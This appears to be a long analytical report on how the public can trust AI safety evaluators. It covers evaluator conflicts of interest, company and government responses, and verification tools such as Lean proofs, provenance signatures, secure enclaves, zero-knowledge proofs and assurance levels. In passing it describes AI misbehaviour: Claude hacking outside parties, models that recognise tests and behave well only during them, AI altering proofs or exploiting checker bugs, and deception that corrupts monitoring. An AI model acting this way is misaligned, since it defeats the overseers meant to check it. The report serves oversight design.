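A competitor's stake in an evaluator would bias it against the developer being assessed, whereas the developer's own stake would bias it in the developer's favour. If Goodfire approved an OpenAI model despite a financial link to Anthropic, readers should find the approval more convincing than usual, but they should be more doubtful of any criticism. Readers can adjust for this if they read the disclosure. An evaluator's job talks with the developer being assessed are more worrying because they could make a favourable report less trustworthy, and developers already have a reason to buy favourable reports.

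Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited back, and Gyges makes the same point about METR's position at Anthropic. No disclosure form can remove this pressure, since it affects every evaluator a company can turn away.

The evaluators have some good answers. When Bak-Coleman published an earlier criticism of the Forum, people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts even if the checklist has no specific question about them. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks because METR disclosed them. In such a small field, banning everyone with a recent connection to a developer might exclude many of the people who understand the systems best.

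The field's small size is a reason to let former employees take part, but the form should still disclose their last job. Adding a question about jobs held in the previous four years and any current job talks would take evaluators almost no extra work. Bak-Coleman complains that about a third of the standard's 39 references are to its authors' own work, but this is less important because it doesn't show that any particular rule is wrong.

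The mock-jury experiments suggest that more disclosure may also make audiences trust evaluators less. Gyges and Bak-Coleman took much of their evidence against METR from METR's own disclosures. An evaluator with the same ties that disclosed nothing would have been harder to criticise, so readers who judge evaluators only by how many conflicts they admit will tend to reward secrecy.

### What companies did with the findings

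The Belfer Center's study, described earlier, found few documented company responses to significant risks, counting only specific measures such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access. It also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal procedures like those bodies use for access, repairs and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

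Some of what Anthropic did in 2026 would probably not meet that definition. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. Anthropic sent METR a revised version in March, and METR expected the company to update the public version to match. Revising a report does not make the model safer, though it may show that the company takes criticism seriously.

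In May, METR (2026) published its review of another Anthropic report, which had rated the risk from AI that automates research as very low. METR judged that the report did not adequately support that rating. It was still questioning Anthropic's arguments in October and November, which could mean that Anthropic had ignored the earlier criticism or that each new model had raised problems neither side knew how to solve.

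Companies also responded to the incidents themselves. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. This may have required a greater sacrifice than many of the responses the Belfer Center counted, but nobody outside the companies can say whether the evaluators' reports influenced it.

Evaluators cannot force a company to do anything. In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She said these tools include common standards of measurement and a legal duty to fix the faults that testers find. On this view, the Belfer Center's figures are better evidence of evaluators' lack of power than of whether companies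 believe them.

### Officials who doubted the risk and the evaluators

Legislators sometimes hear a company's explanation before any outsider has checked it. Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which its model Claude had hacked outside parties, and blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, the company later walked back this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the letter better. Members of Congress who had believed the letter would have had to see the correction to learn that the explanation had changed.

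Some White House officials doubted AI safety evaluators or the risks they studied. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). A few days later, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Yet the White House preferred the industry to police itself, and one official said that the companies had the most expertise. These positions are hard to reconcile, because companies that check themselves are even less independent than the evaluators. But different officials may have held them.

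People suggested some unusual replacements. A former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a celebrated programmer whose reputation would be his main qualification for persuading the public. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Rivals have every reason to look for faults, so their approval would be convincing, but their criticism would be easy to dismiss for the same reason. Companies also might not want to show competitors their unreleased models.

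Despite these doubts, the White House asked for outside auditors. On 3 December it announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them and to form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dating from 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" remark.

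A government can support audits without accepting the auditors' view of the risk. It may want to reassure voters or avoid stricter laws.

The accord also leaves much unsettled. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor would recreate the arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. A company could also meet the deadline by hiring an established evaluator and still not persuade the officials who distrust such evaluators.

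### What the critics objected to

None of the critics discussed here accused anyone of forging a safety report. The table gives the main reason for each objection. "Weak method" means the tests or reasoning did not support the conclusion.

| Who objected | What they objected to | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Critics reported by Curi | METR and other evaluators | Partiality |
| Gyges | METR as a check on Anthropic | Partiality |
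| Bak-Coleman | The AEF-1 standard | Partiality |
| METR, May | Anthropic's February claim about automated research | Weak method |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's August claim about misalignment | Weak method |
| METR, November | Anthropic's August claim about automated research | Weak method |
| Cotra | Talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI risk | Weak method |
| Eric Syphard of the contractor Booz Allen | Evaluations that measure only performance | Weak method |
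| A reader on LessWrong | OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation | Restricted evidence |
| Brinsa | Anthropic's redactions | Restricted evidence |

In total, five objections concerned method, three concerned partiality, two concerned restricted evidence, and none alleged forgery. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) likewise reports questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

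All five objections to method came from professional AI evaluators. The critics who accused evaluators of partiality mostly discussed the evaluators' friends, funders and former employers. This fits the mock-jury research, in which people who could not judge an expert's method relied on the expert's credentials and pay. Outsiders may also find it easier to learn where an evaluator used to work than to find a flaw in a test that the company has partly redacted.

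No one claimed these reports were forged, which is unsurprising because they all had known authors who could confirm them. A leaked document would be a better test, but none of these cases involved one.

Ten objections are also too few to show that forgery claims are rare. Even in a random sample, finding none in ten would be consistent with forgery claims making up as much as a quarter of all objections (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). These ten came from cases that attracted attention, not from a random sample, and choosing different critics would have changed the totals.

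Public comments on AI safety reports do not show how many people believed them, because people who doubt a report are more likely to write about it. Suppose 1,000 people read a report and 900 believe it. If 1% of the believers and 20% of the doubters publish a comment, there will be 9 favourable comments and 20 hostile ones. Someone who counted the comments would wrongly conclude that most readers doubted the report.

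Some news coverage suggests that quiet acceptance is common. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story on Scripps News, attributed METR's November finding to "an independent monitoring group", and Fortune called METR and Redwood independent research firms. Readers who accepted those descriptions without comment would not appear in any count of objections.

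## Ways to let a sceptic check the claim

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Mathematicians had reason to be wary, because people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic also stood to gain from a famous result. Yet experts certified the proof as correct within a day.

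They could do this because Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Few claims by an interested party have been so easy for sceptics to test, so this one is a useful standard for AI safety claims.

### How a computer checked the proof

A proof in a journal leaves out steps that expert readers can fill in. A formal proof, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), spells out everything down to the basic rules of logic. It is usually too long for people to check, but a program can check it because each step is simple.

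The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for confidence:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
- Two programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
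- Several checking programs accepted the proof, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on University of Waterloo computers and provides the scripts so anyone can repeat it. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the argument for human readers. The second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen assumptions it did not prove. Mathematicians could therefore be confident the hypothesis was true before they understood why.

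A sceptic did not have to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, since an invalid proof should fail the check whoever wrote it. That largely removes two obstacles, forgery and a biased evaluator. But checking takes a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician whom Anthropic had asked to examine an earlier proof of 13 million lines, describes running out of memory until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores. Borrowing the company's computer means trusting the company a little again, which Rubinstein avoided by using a university's.

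### What mathematicians still had to trust

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a formal version that looks right but does not exclude zero, so it is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³). Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it.

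A valid formal proof can still mislead readers if it doesn't match the paper it comes with. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw the Lean code could easily have assumed so. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) adds that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so a sound formal proof may not show that the written one is sound.

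A sceptic also has to trust the checking program. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. Lean's checker accepted it because of a bug. A slightly outdated version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of a different bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator.

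In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that a second checker adds much and knows of no case where one caught an error the first had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, one of which had already been fixed. Both have a point. If each checker has a 1% chance of accepting a false proof, two independent checkers would both accept it only once in 10,000 times. But their failures are not independent when an AI system searches for a proof that both will accept.

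Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under heavy human supervision, and that bugs in the software used to build it could still cause errors. Claude helped produce both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that checked it. A sceptic who disliked this could rely on the third-party checkers instead. Breitner, who supervised the work, has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

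### Why a safety claim has no such checker

In the earlier example, a developer claimed that no group of AI agents could run for long without human knowledge. Proving this as mathematicians prove theorems would require exact definitions of "for long" and "human knowledge", as well as a formal description of the model, the company's computers, its staff and everything the agents might try. Experts can vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because it fits in a few lines, but a formal statement of the safety claim would be very long, and any mistake in it could be the loophole that the agents use.

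Proofs can still establish narrow properties of software, such as that a program never deletes a log entry. That would be useful, but a model with such a property could still do harm in other ways. Safety claims also go out of date, unlike proved theorems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system.

Evaluators can still borrow parts of the method. The table lists several proposals, the obstacles each could reduce, and the kind of test each has had.

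| Proposal | Obstacle it reduces | Tested on audiences? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and provenance labels | Forgery | Yes, with news, social media posts and speech |
| Tests in secure hardware | Forged results and partial evaluators | No, only as engineering |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Forged results and partial evaluators | No, only as engineering |
| Higher assurance levels | Deception by the company and some poor tests | No, and only the lowest levels are in use |
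| Repeat tests by critics | Partial evaluators, some poor tests and perhaps unwillingness to believe | Not for AI, and not with critics |

### Signatures and provenance records

To sign a report, an evaluator's software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the report. It then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the evaluator holds, to produce a signature. A reader's software recomputes the hash and uses the evaluator's public key to check that the signature matches. If someone had changed a failure rate from 12% to 2%, the check would fail.

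Signatures would also help with disputed leaks. If a company's systems signed every log entry as they created it, the company could hardly call a leaked entry a forgery, provided the leaker had copied the signature. But someone who sees only a screenshot can't check the signature, and a forger can sign a fake report with their own key under a name that resembles the evaluator's.

The leading standard for photographs, video and sound, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that even a valid record does not show that the event in the picture happened. Signing equipment can also fail. According to *Content Credentials*, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras in 2025 after someone found a way to combine fake images with real photographs and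 still get a valid signature.

### Do provenance labels help people judge?

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation Twitter feed with honest and deceptive posts. Participants rated each post's accuracy, then rated it again after provenance records were added to the feed. When all the records were valid, ratings of deceptive posts fell by 0.35 points and ratings of honest posts hardly changed, so the records helped participants tell the two apart without making them more sceptical in general.

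The researchers also showed some participants a feed in which a few records were incomplete or invalid. The table compares these participants' ratings with those of people who saw the same posts with valid records.

| Fault in the record | Effect on an honest post | Effect on a deceptive post |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | −0.43 | No clear effect |
| Invalid | −1.16 | −0.54 |

Faulty records reduced belief in honest posts more than in deceptive ones. Each figure comes from a single post, and people had initially believed the honest posts more, so belief in them had further to fall. Still, two of the five researchers worked at Adobe, which has adopted the standard, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate this problem.

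Feng and colleagues think participants confused the reliability of the record with the reliability of the content. Whether the participants were mistaken depends on whether faulty records come mainly from forgers or also from honest evaluators. If evaluators adopt signatures slowly and with errors, many honest reports will have broken signatures or none, and a fault will be weak evidence of forgery. Once nearly every honest report has a valid signature, a fault should worry readers much more.

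*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, reports a larger experiment in which 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway judged previews of news articles. The labels increased trust in the platforms and, according to Adobe Research, made news images seem more transparent and credible. More trust is a gain only if the source deserves it, and these results do not show whether the labels made people better at rejecting deceptive images.

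Labels may also fail to change people's minds about where an image came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real photograph or an AI-generated image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. People who thought their image was AI-generated rated the news outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when it was a real photograph.

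In Erscoi and Kinnunen's study of fake speech, *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 people marked the parts of recordings that sounded artificial. Some saw a label saying that the audio came from a trusted source. The label had no clear overall effect on accuracy, but people who saw it spent about half a minute less on each recording. If that result holds up in a larger sample, a label could make people less careful without making them more accurate, which would help a forger who can copy the label.

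### Running the test in secure hardware

A signed report can still describe a test that the evaluator never ran, or one that the company passed by supplying a different model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot look inside or interfere. It would work as follows:

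1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The enclave starts up, and its chip signs a statement of exactly what software it is running. Both sides check the statement.
3. The company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in the test, both encrypted, so neither side sees the other's secrets.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions.
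5. It publishes the statement in a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that took the test.

An evaluator could test a company's model with secret questions inside a secure chip, so that neither of them could alter the result and the company could not train its model on the questions. Readers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several such chips. Running the same test on chips from different manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of them could leak the model.

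The prototype used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit into memory. Producing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and took about 110 times as long. The researchers expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to cut the extra cost to about five times the normal price. Brundage and colleagues describe a pilot on such processors with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, but it used only small systems that were not in public use.

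### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. It shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret and prevents the company from substituting another later. It then runs the model on the test and produces a proof that the answers came from that model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests using such proofs to confirm a model's accuracy.

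Many of these proofs rely on random checks. If a company fakes part of the calculation and each check has a 50% chance of exposing it, 20 independent checks would all miss the fake only about once in a million times (0.5²⁰). The company could cheat if it chose the checks, so the checks usually come from a hash of what it has already committed to. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies this technique to a language model, and its proofs stay the same size however large the model is.

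Most of the computation goes into producing the proofs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) judges that this takes too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it concerns how a company trained a model rather than how the model did in a test. It also only estimates the computation required, by adding up measurements of separate operations.

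Both methods can show that a stated model got a stated result on a stated test, but not that the test measures safety. Suppose a test passes 60% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones. Even if the result is guaranteed to be genuine, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and should raise an undecided reader's confidence from 50% to 55%. In the earlier worked example, a much better test raised it to 83% even though one report in ten was fraudulent. The cryptography will also certify a good result from a model that recognises the test and behaves well only while it lasts.

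A company could also run 20 honest tests and publish the proof only for the best result. To prevent this, it would have to register each test in a public log before running it.

### Four levels of assurance

Many safety claims are about the company as well as the model, and an enclave can't show whether managers ignored a warning. To check these claims, people have to look inside the company. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues define would show readers how much an auditor was able to examine. The forecasts in the table date from January 2026.

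| Level | Access | What the audit can catch | What it can miss | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or months of outside access to the model, some confidential information | Obvious dangers and failures | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months of access to internal records, sample logs and staff | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed systems | Early to mid-2026 |
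| 3, high | Years of access to all models, training data and decisions | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

They estimate that the first level costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. The top two could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and, in the near term, the second for the leading companies. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic looks closest to the second level.

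The levels would make it harder to pass off a quick test as a thorough investigation. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's tests, which can expose poor tests and selective reporting. From the third level up, someone other than the company must pay the auditors. The reform in Gujarat had a similar payment rule and also assigned auditors to factories at random.

At a higher level, the auditor sees more evidence, but the reader may not, as the redactions in METR's assessment showed. Rules about auditors' independence, such as AEF-1, therefore matter more at the higher levels.

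Nobody has tested how audiences respond to the levels. Honest labels could put people off, since "limited assurance" sounds like a warning even when it describes the best audit available. They could also reassure people too much. A forger could invent a "Level 4" audit as easily as a certification label.

### Letting critics repeat the test

A sceptic who distrusts every auditor may still believe a fellow sceptic. Suppose a friendly auditor passes 95% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, while a hostile critic passes 60% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones. The table shows how confident an undecided reader should be that the system is safe after hearing each one's verdict.

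| Who ran the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly auditor | 70% | 8% |
| Hostile critic | 92% | 30% |

A critic's approval is much stronger evidence than a friend's. A developer confident in its system has reason to invite its harshest competent critics to check its claims. Refusing them gives readers some reason for doubt, but only a weak one, because companies also have secrets to protect.

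Critics can repeat a test only if they know how the first team ran it. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, and only some gave details of the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act on its own. Without those details, a different result could mean that the first evaluator was wrong or that the second used different software. Rubinstein's published scripts are a better example.

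Critics should also be able to design their own tests, because repeating a poor test gives the same poor answer. A secure enclave could make this practical by letting a critic run a secret test without seeing the model's parameters, while preventing the company from seeing the questions or changing the score. Before the test, both sides could publish what they think a pass and a fail would show. It would then be harder for a critic who had accepted the test to dismiss a good result, or for the company to dismiss a bad one.

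Audiences may undervalue replication, since the laypeople Wiechert and colleagues tested did not distinguish replications from original studies. The participants were not told whether the second team had wanted to prove the first one wrong. Lay readers may appreciate a headline such as "Company's fiercest critic confirms its result" more easily than the word "replication", but no one has tested this.
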